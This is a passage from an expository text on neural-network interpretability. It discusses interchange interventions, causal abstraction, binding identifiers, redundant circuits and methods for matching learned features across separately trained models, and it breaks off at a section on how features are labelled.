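### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces part of an activation vector with its value on another input, chosen to test a specific hypothesis about what that part does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that has four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$. The answer is "yes" if the pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_3, x_4)$ both match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm works out whether $x_1 = x_2$ ($B_1$), then whether $x_3 = x_4$ ($B_2$), and answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

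They also describe a small network for this task. Two of its hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which are both zero exactly when $x_1 = x_2$. We can test whether these units carry $B_1$ as follows:

1. We run the network on the base input $(1, 1, 0, 1)$. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no".
2. We run it on the source input $(1, 0, 1, 1)$. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "no".
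3. We run the base input again, but replace the activations of the two units with their values from the source run.
4. We compare the output with the algorithm's. With $B_1$ taken from the source and $B_2$ from the base, neither pair matches, so the algorithm answers "yes".

The network answers "yes" too. Neither input gives this answer by itself, so the result is good evidence that the two units carry $B_1$.

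Interchange accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{Net}(x_n;\, h_S \leftarrow h_S(x'_n)) = \mathrm{Alg}(x_n;\, B \leftarrow B(x'_n))\,\big].$$

Here $x_n$ is the base input, $x'_n$ is the source input, $h_S$ is the part of the activations that we copy and $B$ is the matching variable in the algorithm. For a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50 per cent.

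The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if the two agree under every corresponding intervention. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own group of units.

Groups of neurons in trained networks rarely match an algorithm's variables this neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a network that had learned the equality task. No groups of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but the researchers found a match after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. An alignment map is a function that converts activations into new coordinates, as this rotation does. Researchers apply the map to the activations from both runs, swap some of the new coordinates,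 and convert the result back into activations.

### Binding identifiers

Some features seem to exist only to differ from one another. Suppose a language model reads that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, it has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this by adding matching tags, called binding identifiers, to the activation vectors of each person and country:

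$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), \qquad Z_{\text{France}} = g(\text{France}) + b_A(0).$$

Bob and Thailand get $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$. When asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

The researchers estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many texts, so that the particular people and countries cancelled out. They could then exchange the tags by adding this difference to one vector and subtracting it from the other. The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy, measured against the original text.

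| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model pair each person with the wrong country, and swapping both sets restored the right answers. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect.

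Exchanging both sets of tags is like swapping $i$ with $-i$. It preserves every match between tags, so the answers to questions about who lives where stay the same and can't be used to single out either tag. But exchanging the tags on only one side shows that there are two, because "does not match" holds between them but not between either tag and itself. This makes the tags weakly discernible in this vocabulary. If we can also observe the order of the text, we can single them out, since the same tag always goes to the first pair.

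The geometry of these tags closely matches their causal role. The model's accuracy was high when the tags were far apart and fell to about 50 per cent when Feng and Steinhardt moved one tag towards the other. Many new combinations of the original tags also worked.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that such tags may have no interpretation in terms of the network's inputs or outputs. The tags link one vector to another without describing either, so someone looking for a shared topic in the texts where a tag occurs might find none. An SAE might miss the tags if their directions vary from text to text.

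Later work found that tags are only part of how models bind things together. Feng and Steinhardt had already found a question-answering task in which models used another mechanism. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used interchange interventions to separate three signals. Their base text was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. In the source text, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about her. They copied the activation vector at the last token from the source run into the base run. A signal for the second position would produce "jam", a signal for the name Ann would produce "ale", and a pointer to the answer itself would produce "pie".

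All three signals affected the output. In lists of 20 pairs or triples, the positional signal dominated at the beginning and end but explained only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. On one task, predictions based on all three signals had a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1 to the model's output distribution, compared with 0.44 for the positional signal alone. The positional signal is much like a binding identifier, but the other two depend on which person or food the text mentions.

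### Many circuits in one network

The researchers in these experiments tested predictions from hypotheses they already had, but other hypotheses might have passed the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute this, such as "$a$ or $b$, and not both" or "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". The researchers listed every circuit in the network, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

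They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, by assigning ranges of its activation to "true" and "false". An interpretation was valid if every gate gave the right result for the gates feeding into it. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, and there were more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that implemented them. They found 159 such places with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

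As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

Despite these results, a neuron's effects are still well defined, because setting it to some value and leaving the rest of the network intact fixes the output. But we may be able to describe the neuron as "$a$ or $b$" in one valid interpretation and as "$a$ without $b$" in another. If features are the variables of the algorithm that a network implements, these tests don't determine which features the network has.

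The problem also occurs in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. They searched for circuits while penalising overlap with circuits already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections.

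These circuits worked when the researchers cut all other connections, but that doesn't show that each does the same job in the intact model. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, roughly chance, even though more than nine tenths of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the shared connections were essential or other parts of the model interfered.

Yavuz avoided this problem by leaving the rest of the network in place. In one experiment, small language models answered a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer, Scar, depends on first identifying Simba. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a run in which they were asked only for the main character made the models prefer "Simba". Across three models and various riddles, copying all 12 neurons together changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, either of two separate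 subsets of the 12 was enough to change it. Different neurons can therefore have the same effect on an answer, and we need their locations or other effects to tell them apart.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so this kind of redundancy also occurs outside toy networks. Redundancy also makes it harder to compare two models' algorithms without describing them, because the map between two causal models need not be unique, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

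### Any algorithm in any network

Alignment maps make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any one-to-one function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. Causal abstraction then gives no information about how a particular network works.

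The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activation vectors, and that at every layer some activation vector leads to each possible output. It also assumes that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables and that the set of possible inputs is countable. A sufficiently complicated map can then work like a lookup table that identifies the input from the activation vector and gives the values of the algorithm's variables. After an interchange, the inverse map converts the new combination of values into an activation vector that leads to the algorithm's output for those values.

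Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the equality task, they achieved more than 80 per cent interchange accuracy on a network with random weights. For sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, the algorithm had one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Their maps reached 100 per cent on language models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can solve the task. Most of the solution must have come from the maps.

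Accuracy was low when the researchers tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training. For another equality algorithm, which copies the first input before doing anything else, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map, apparently because the maps were too small. But a flexible map scored 100 per cent on an untrained network, so high interchange accuracy with such a map isn't good evidence that a network has the features in question.

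### Which maps to allow

An obvious reply is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones such as rotations. This helped in experiments by Sutter and colleagues, where interchange accuracy for a Pythia model under linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training.

One justification for this restriction is that transformer blocks read the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, so later layers can easily use linearly arranged information. But networks can also use non-linear arrangements. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in a vector's length, although in 2025 they knew of no pretrained language model with a non-linear causal variable. Assuming linearity also makes it hard to test whether representations are linear. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity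 tracking* (2026) estimates binding identifiers as differences between averages, and warns that its interventions may understate the mechanism if binding information is non-linear.

Geiger and colleagues propose a different justification. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that we can find in it using some map. But they argue that only some of these algorithms are good explanations, and that a good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases.

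They describe a circuit for the equality task with two internal units. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs. The circuit outputs $D_2$, so changing $D_1$ has no effect on the answer. But the second pair matches exactly when $D_1 = D_2$, so we can recode the two units without losing information as $B_1$ and $B_2$, which record whether the first and second pairs match. In the recoded circuit, changing $B_1$ does affect the answer. However, to change $B_1$ in the original circuit, we have to replace the function that computes $D_2$, because setting $D_1$ to a new value isn't enough.

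A system that follows the equality algorithm compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results. If it learns to recognise arrows, it should be able to answer questions about pairs of arrows using the same final step. A system that computes the whole answer directly may have to learn to do this separately. The maps that failed on new names failed a test of this kind.

I think this is a better reason for restricting maps than linearity by itself, because we can test a map's predictions, and a non-linear map could pass a test that a linear one fails. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests further safeguards, including separate groups of units for each variable and interventions on several variables at once, but says they only reduce the problem. None of these restrictions guarantees a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues found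 their many interpretations without using flexible maps to recode the activation space.

### Colours and shapes

There can be more than one way to count the features of even a simple network with a simple map. Suppose a network sorts pictures into blue cubes, blue eggs, red cubes and red eggs. One layer has two activations, $h = (c, s)$, where $c$ is $1$ for blue and $-1$ for red, and $s$ is $1$ for a cube and $-1$ for an egg. The next layer gives "blue cube" a score of $c + s$, "red cube" a score of $-c + s$, and so on, and the network chooses the label with the highest score.

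We can say that this layer has two features, colour and shape. We can also say that it has four, one for each kind of object, with directions from the origin to $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Each picture then activates exactly one feature. We could even treat each picture as a feature of its own.

To turn a blue cube into a red cube, we can change the colour feature from $1$ to $-1$, or switch off "blue cube" and switch on "red cube". Either way, $h$ moves from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$, so the output changes in the same way. The same is true of partial changes. Setting colour to zero gives $(0, 1)$, and so does setting "blue cube" and "red cube" to half strength each. Both descriptions correctly predict the effects of these interventions, so the interventions don't settle whether there are two features or four.

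The descriptions differ in what they let us predict. Suppose we have never shown the network a red egg. If colour and shape contribute separately, we can calculate its activation vector from the other three:

$$(1, -1) + (-1, 1) - (1, 1) = (-1, -1).$$

The description with two features, colour and shape, correctly predicts that changing the colour has the same effect on cubes and eggs. The list of four object features doesn't predict this, so the two-feature description explains more with fewer features. That could change if a later layer had a unit that responded only to blue cubes, because changing the colour would then affect cubes and eggs differently, and we would need to mention the combination. The list of four objects is also useful for checking the network's behaviour on each kind of object. Which description is better depends partly on the network and partly on what we want to do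 with it.

### What interventions add to geometry

Measuring effects gives us more ways to tell features apart. We couldn't single out feature C or D in the earlier table by firing rates and cosines, but if removing C made the network's predictions much worse and removing D hardly changed them, we could identify C by its effect. We could still do so after reordering the features, rotating the residual stream or rescaling a unit, because none of these changes alters what happens when we remove a feature.

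Interventions can also show that a geometric difference doesn't affect the network's computation. Two directions may have low cosine similarity and still have the same effect on every later layer.

A difference in effects isn't enough to identify which directions are features. For small changes, the effect of adding a vector $\delta$ to the activations is approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is a matrix that depends on the input. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ have different effects, then $v_1 + v_2$ and other mixtures will usually have different effects too. In a round cloud of activation vectors, every direction could have its own effect, so we would still have no basis for choosing a pair. We would need to find something in the later layers that singles out particular directions, such as a ReLU unit that stays at zero until the activation along one direction passes a threshold. If the later layers respond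 smoothly and in much the same way to every direction in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$, interventions give us no reason to prefer one pair to another.

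## Matching features across models without labels

So far we have compared features within one network, or between several dictionaries for the same network. Features in two separately trained networks are harder to compare. The networks' coordinates are unrelated, and their activation vectors may have different numbers of entries, so we can't meaningfully take the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Can we still establish that both networks have the same feature before we say what it is about?

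### The dispute over state spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space, and that two concepts are similar if their positions are close. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this account doesn't let us compare two minds. We can compare positions only within one space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions stand for the same properties. To check that, we would have to know when two dimensions have the same meaning, and this, they wrote, "is surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

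Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, illustrate the problem with two people's concepts of Nebraska. One thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension the second's lacks, and we can't tell from Churchland's account how similar this makes their concepts.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can ignore the dimensions and compare distances:

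1. We run both networks on the same $m$ inputs and record the activation vectors at a hidden layer.
2. For each network, we calculate the distance between every two vectors, which gives a list of $m(m-1)/2$ numbers.
3. We calculate the correlation between the two lists.

Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space doesn't change the distances between its points, and differences in overall scale don't affect the correlation. The spaces can also have different numbers of dimensions.

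To test the method, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways. Three encodings recorded how much light a sample reflected at 12 wavelengths, using between 12 and 96 numbers. The fourth gave only the sample's place in the list, as three digits, which still carried some information because the list was ordered by colour.

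In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding but different starting weights, and above 0.8 between networks with different encodings of the light measurements. Some of this agreement may come from the inputs, because the distances under two of these encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 before training.

A second experiment makes that explanation less likely. Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, all trained on the light measurements, had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other but only 0.23 with their inputs. However, their correlation with networks trained on places in the list was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation to the shorter training in this experiment. Networks may also be able to learn to give the same colour names without arranging the colours in the same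 way.

### What a high correlation can hide

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated the colour experiments with similar results, then trained networks to recognise faces. One set of photographs showed ten people and the other fifteen. Townsend compared the distances between all photographs, as Laakso and Cottrell had done for colours, and the distances between people's average positions.

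| Hidden units | Photographs of | Correlation, all photographs | Correlation, averages for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 people | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 80 | 15 people | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 | 10 people | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 25 | 15 people | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The smaller networks put photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. This alone produced a high overall correlation, even though there was almost no agreement between the networks on which people were similar. Two networks can therefore score high because they sort their inputs into the same groups, even if the relations between those groups differ.

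Neuroscientists use a closely related method to compare brains with computer models. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes how hard it is to match the units of a model to the cells or regions in a brain recording. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that the method can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanisms, which fits Townsend's results.

### Neural states and contents

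Laakso and Cottrell described their measure as a criterion of similar content. Fodor and Lepore replied that it could at most show that two creatures with different numbers of neurons are in similar brain states. The axes of a neural space measure the activity of neurons and don't stand for properties the way the axes of a semantic space do, so states with matching positions in two neural spaces need not have the same content.

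They also doubted that matching positions are enough to make two brain states the same kind. Suppose a pattern of activity in a small brain causes an animal to flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and keep the connections between them, the pattern might have a different effect or none, depending on the other neurons.

The first objection seems correct, but we can still match features as vehicles. The second is more serious for our purposes, and is another reason to test the effects of features as well as compare their positions.

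### Matching by relations alone

Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare, because each colour sample produced a point in each network. Churchland thought we could often do without this information. As Townsend explains, Churchland imagined two networks that sort faces into four families. In each network, he joined the typical points for the four families with lines to form a solid shape. There would generally be only one way to fit one shape onto the other, and that fit would show which points correspond.

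The Gromov-Wasserstein objective makes this idea precise. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the first network, and $d'_{kl}$ the distance between points $k$ and $l$ in the second. We look for the matching $T$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} \big(d_{ij} - d'_{kl}\big)^2\, T_{ik}\, T_{jl}.$$

Here $T_{ik}$ is the weight with which we match $i$ to $k$. The weights cannot be negative, and the total weight for each point is fixed in advance. If we allow only one-to-one pairings, and write $\pi(i)$ for the partner of $i$, this becomes, up to a constant factor,

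$$\sum_{i,j} \big(d_{ij} - d'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)^2 .$$

We can also use cosines, $s_{ij}$ and $s'_{kl}$, instead of distances. When we expand the squared differences, the sums of $s_{ij}^2$ and $s'^2_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$ are the same for every pairing, so the best pairing maximises $\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\, s'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$.

The Hungarian algorithm, which researchers use to match two SAEs for the same network, can't solve this problem. It needs a fixed score for each possible pair, but here the score for pairing $i$ with $k$ depends on how we pair all the other points. Vedula, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable unsupervised alignment of general metric and non-metric structures* that this is a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best pairing. Even 20 points have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible pairings, so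 researchers use approximate methods.

### Two equally good pairings

The earlier example of four features A, B, C and D, in which C and D have the same cosines with everything else, shows when this method fails. Suppose a second network has features W, X, Y and Z with these cosines:

| Pair in the first network | Cosine | Pair in the second network | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | W and X | 0.3 |
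| A and C; A and D | 0.1 | W and Y; W and Z | 0.1 |
| B and C; B and D | 0.2 | X and Y; X and Z | 0.2 |
| C and D | −0.4 | Y and Z | −0.4 |

There are 24 ways to pair the features. If we match A with W and B with X, we can match C with Y and D with Z, or C with Z and D with Y. Both pairings preserve every cosine, so both have a total squared error of zero. If we wrongly match A with X and B with W, four cosines are off by 0.1, which gives a total squared error of 0.04, counting each pair of features once. The method therefore identifies the partners of A and B but not those of C and D.

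If a structure has a nontrivial automorphism, applying it before a perfect pairing gives another perfect pairing. More precise measurements don't help choose between the pairings if the symmetry is exact.

A small asymmetry can make the best match unique. Suppose C has a cosine of 0.12 with A, while D still has 0.10, and Y and Z have cosines of 0.12 and 0.10 with W. Matching C with Y then gives a mismatch of 0, while matching C with Z gives a mismatch of 0.0008.

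But the asymmetry has to be larger than the differences between the networks. Suppose that C and Y fire on the same sentences, and so do D and Z, but Y's cosine with W is 0.11 and Z's is 0.13. The squared differences now sum to $0.01^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.0010$ for the correct pairing and $0.01^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.0002$ for the incorrect one, so the method would choose the incorrect pairing.

*More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) studies this problem with colours. If a set of hues formed an evenly spaced ring, we could turn the ring by one step or reflect it without changing any distance. Redesigning the experiment in advance, without looking at what the models had learned, reduced catastrophic matching failures from 75 per cent to 2 per cent across 93 model representations. How well a design distinguished between models was almost unrelated to how well it let researchers recover the correct pairing.

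Another remedy is to add a measurement that distinguishes C from D and Y from Z, such as the order in which they fire.

### Translating between text embeddings

Real networks may have few exact symmetries, so matching by relations alone is worth testing in practice. Much of the evidence comes from text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed vec2vec, which translates vectors from one such model into the space of another. For each pair of models, they used two separate sets of a million short texts, so vec2vec never had vectors for the same text from both models.

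Vec2vec learns maps from both spaces into a shared space and back out. Its training objective has several parts:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the maps improve until it can't.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return almost unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return almost unchanged.
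- Translation should preserve the similarities between different vectors.

To test the result, the researchers translated vectors for new texts and found the nearest of 8,192 real vectors from the other model to each translation. The table gives the share of texts for which the nearest vector was the correct one. The last column uses medical records, which were unlike the training texts.

| Translation | No translation | vec2vec | vec2vec, medical records |
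|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Granite | 0% | 95% | 9% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows are strong evidence that two embedding models can have nearly the same geometry. The last row is not evidence for the method, because the vectors of GTE and Stella matched without any translation. GTE, Stella and E5 all build on an earlier network, BERT. Of the 20 translations the researchers tested, six were between these three models.

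The medical records show that a map can work well on one kind of text and poorly on another. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times for each pair of models and kept the best result.

The third part of the objective, translating a vector there and back, can't confirm that a match is correct because it can't detect a swap between symmetric features. If the map takes C to Z and the reverse map takes Z to C, every vector returns to where it started.

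Jha and colleagues also tried Gromov-Wasserstein matching, and made the task easier by supplying vectors for the same texts from both models, in an unknown order. The method still found almost none of the correct pairs. When matching Granite vectors to GTR vectors, it gave the correct vector an average rank of about 2,774, compared with 1.19 for vec2vec and about 4,096 by chance.

Matching whole groups of texts works better. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the complicated training with a few steps:

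1. Sort the vectors from each model into clusters, and calculate the cosines between the centres of the clusters.
2. Find the pairing of clusters that best preserves these cosines, using the sum above.
3. Describe every text by its similarity to each cluster centre, as one might describe a place by its distance from several landmarks. Texts with similar descriptions become approximate partners.
4. Find the rotation that brings these partners closest together, then improve it by repeatedly finding new partners and adjusting the map.

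The second step can give a wrong answer, so Dar repeats the first two steps several times and combines the results. The method matched or exceeded vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 texts instead of 2 million, so a linear map is enough, at least for these models.

Similar methods work on some other networks. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, trained pairs of image classifiers, then used a rotation to connect the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. They found the rotation without knowing which activation vectors came from the same image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the combined network was 72.8 per cent accurate, and 73.5 per cent accurate when they used known pairs to find the rotation. Word embeddings and other complex spaces often needed some known pairs. The researchers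 suggest that the method works better on spaces with less symmetry.

These experiments match whole spaces, and matching individual features takes a further step. A rotation gives every direction in one network a counterpart in the other, including directions that neither network uses as a feature. To match a latent from the first network, we can rotate its direction and look for a nearby latent in the second. If we find none, the second network may lack the feature, its SAE may have missed it, or the rotation may be inaccurate for that kind of text.

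### Images and captions

Text and image networks are a harder test because their inputs have nothing obvious in common. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, tried to align seven image models with three language models without any image-caption pairs. Like Dar, they matched clusters first and then looked for a rotation.

They measured success by the share of captions that were closer to a translated image than its own caption was. A perfect alignment scores 0 and a random one 0.5. On a standard set of captioned photographs, their method averaged 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while vec2vec was usually close to chance. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, scored 0.0006.

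With 10,000 captions, a score of 0.154 would mean that about 1,540 were closer to a typical image than the correct caption was. The method recovers some broad categories, though it doesn't find the right caption for each image. When the researchers used the alignment to sort pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it chose the right class 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

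Standard measures of geometric similarity between two models predicted how well the alignment would work. For the models in this experiment, we might be able to match a group of features, such as those for outdoor scenes, but we would have little basis for deciding which individual features within the group correspond.

### One dictionary for several models

We can train one dictionary for several models instead of training separate SAEs and matching their features afterward. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this with four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500, for example, is supposed to be the same feature in all four.

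All the models process the same text, so this method uses paired data but no descriptions of what the latents mean. During training, the SAE usually works as follows:

1. It scales each model's latent activations to the same total size and adds them up, so no model dominates.
2. It keeps the latents with the largest sums, which then become the active latents for every model.
3. It uses each model's activations to reconstruct that model's own vector and also the vectors of the other three.

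Half the time, one randomly chosen model selects the latents instead, so that the SAE also learns to work when only one model is available.

When each model selected its own latents, the shared SAE explained 80.3 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate SAEs. Activations of the shared latents correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of latents from separate SAEs matched afterwards. Descriptions of the shared latents fitted the individual models about as well as descriptions of latents from separate SAEs did, at least among latents with clear descriptions.

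With a shared dictionary, researchers don't have to label latents again for every model. But the comparison with separate SAEs does not show that the models share 1.8 times as many features as we would otherwise think. The training objective rewards latents that behave alike in all four models, so some of the agreement comes from the objective. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this, and their tests in which each model selects its own latents remove only the most direct source of agreement.

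A shared latent could also hide a difference between two features. If one model has a feature for bridges and another has one for large structures, the two will often be active on the same texts. An SAE might assign them to one latent because that helps it reconstruct both models' activations. To find out whether the features are the same, we would need texts on which only one of them is active, or interventions on each model.

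### Comparing algorithms without describing them

The methods above compare vectors or latents. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva instead ask whether two models use the same algorithm for a task, without first specifying the algorithm. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

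Their test, called congruity, compares variants of two models. They make each variant by changing components that play no causal role in the model's behaviour on the task, so it should still use the same algorithm, although its activations may be different. In each round, they draw two variants of each model. For each model, they then check whether one variant is closer to the other variant of that model than to a variant of the other model. "Closer" means that a linear map can more accurately convert one set of activation vectors into the other.

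Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of rounds in which the two checks find a model closer to its own variant. The score is

$$1 - \lvert p_1 + p_2 - 1 \rvert .$$

If the models use the same algorithm, a variant should be equally likely to be closer to either, so both shares should be about one half and the score about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, the score is 0. If both shares are 0.7, the score is 0.6. The score can also be 1 if one share is 1 and the other is 0, so it helps to look at both shares. This could happen if one model's variants differ much more than the other's.

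Sun and Toneva first tested this on models whose solutions they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand as transformers. Four sorted the list and checked the result, and two counted to detect duplicates. They then made 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

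Variants of the same solution scored high with each other. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and sorting and counting solutions averaged only 0.01. The scores therefore distinguished individual solutions while also reflecting that sorting methods were more like each other than like counting methods. This is good evidence because the variants had different architectures, so they could not match merely by sharing a design.

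Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. Previous studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of different sizes use another. Sun and Toneva made 10 variants of each model and compared their activations on 200 sentences. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between families was 0.13.

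These results agree with the earlier studies but are less convincing than the results for the hand-written solutions. The GPT-2 and Pythia families also differ in training data and design, either of which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm. Some pairs, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, had unexpectedly high scores that the researchers could not fully explain. A stronger test would include models from different families that use the same algorithm, and models from the same family that use different ones.

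Sun and Toneva also used the test to compare two tasks in GPT-2, identifying parts of speech and predicting the next token. The score was 0.48 across all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. They had expected the higher scores, because predicting these tokens depends mainly on grammar.

We can run this test without describing the algorithm, but we need to know which components we can change without affecting the algorithm. Since a network can contain many circuits that work equally well, the variants may depend on which circuit the researchers found. A high score also applies to the whole computation, and we can't tell from it which feature in one model corresponds to which feature in the other.

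### Shared human data

Separately trained models may agree as much as they do because they are converging on the same statistical model of reality, even when their data and tasks differ. Huh and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for models trained with the same objective on the same type of data: we can learn to translate between their representations without any paired examples.

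A simpler explanation is that the models learn from similar human data. People wrote the texts, took the photographs and decided what was worth recording. Most of this material concerns things that people can see or measure, described in categories that people use. Two networks could learn the same features because their data came from the same culture, even if a network trained on very different data would learn different ones.

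The vec2vec experiments used separate texts for each model, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The texts came from the same collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, and the embedding models had already learned from large amounts of human writing. The image experiment is somewhat stronger evidence, because pixels and words are so different. But people often photograph the things they write about, and the captions described photographs.

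Training on more varied data would help, but it might not show why features match across models. People designed the instruments that produce satellite images and medical scans for particular purposes, so models could learn matching features from them partly because of those design choices. A better test would vary the source of the data and the design of the network separately, then measure how much each affects how closely the features match.

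The models can have the same features even if the objection is right, just as two students can have the same concept because they learned it from the same textbook. The objection does weaken the inference from agreement between models to the structure of the world, because ten models trained on similar data are not ten independent sources of evidence. Recurrence across models is still evidence that a feature is not an accident of one training run, which is the conclusion we need to count features.

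### When two features count as the same

In arguing against Churchland, Fodor and Lepore point out that things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter which. A zircon may look very much like a diamond, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a diamond. Similarly, when we claim that two networks have the same feature, we have to say what we compared. The features might fire on the same texts, have the same relations to other features, or have the same effects on later layers, and each can be true without the others. Whether they also refer to the same thing is a separate question.

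As with latents from different runs, two features can each match a third without matching each other. So if we want to treat matched features as one feature that occurs in many models, we should compare every pair of models directly, not just neighboring models in a chain.

It helps to report how much better the chosen pairing is than the next best one. In our example, A and W fit each other better than they fit any other feature, so we can match them individually. C and D have two equally good pairings, and choosing one would add information that the measurements don't contain. We can still match the pair C and D to the pair Y and Z. Each network then has four features, including two that we can count but can't match individually.

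## How learned features are given meanings

So far we have counted, compared and matched features without deciding what any of them is about. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has a feature for deception also needs labels. An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to inspect, so language models now write most of the labels.

### Writing and scoring a label

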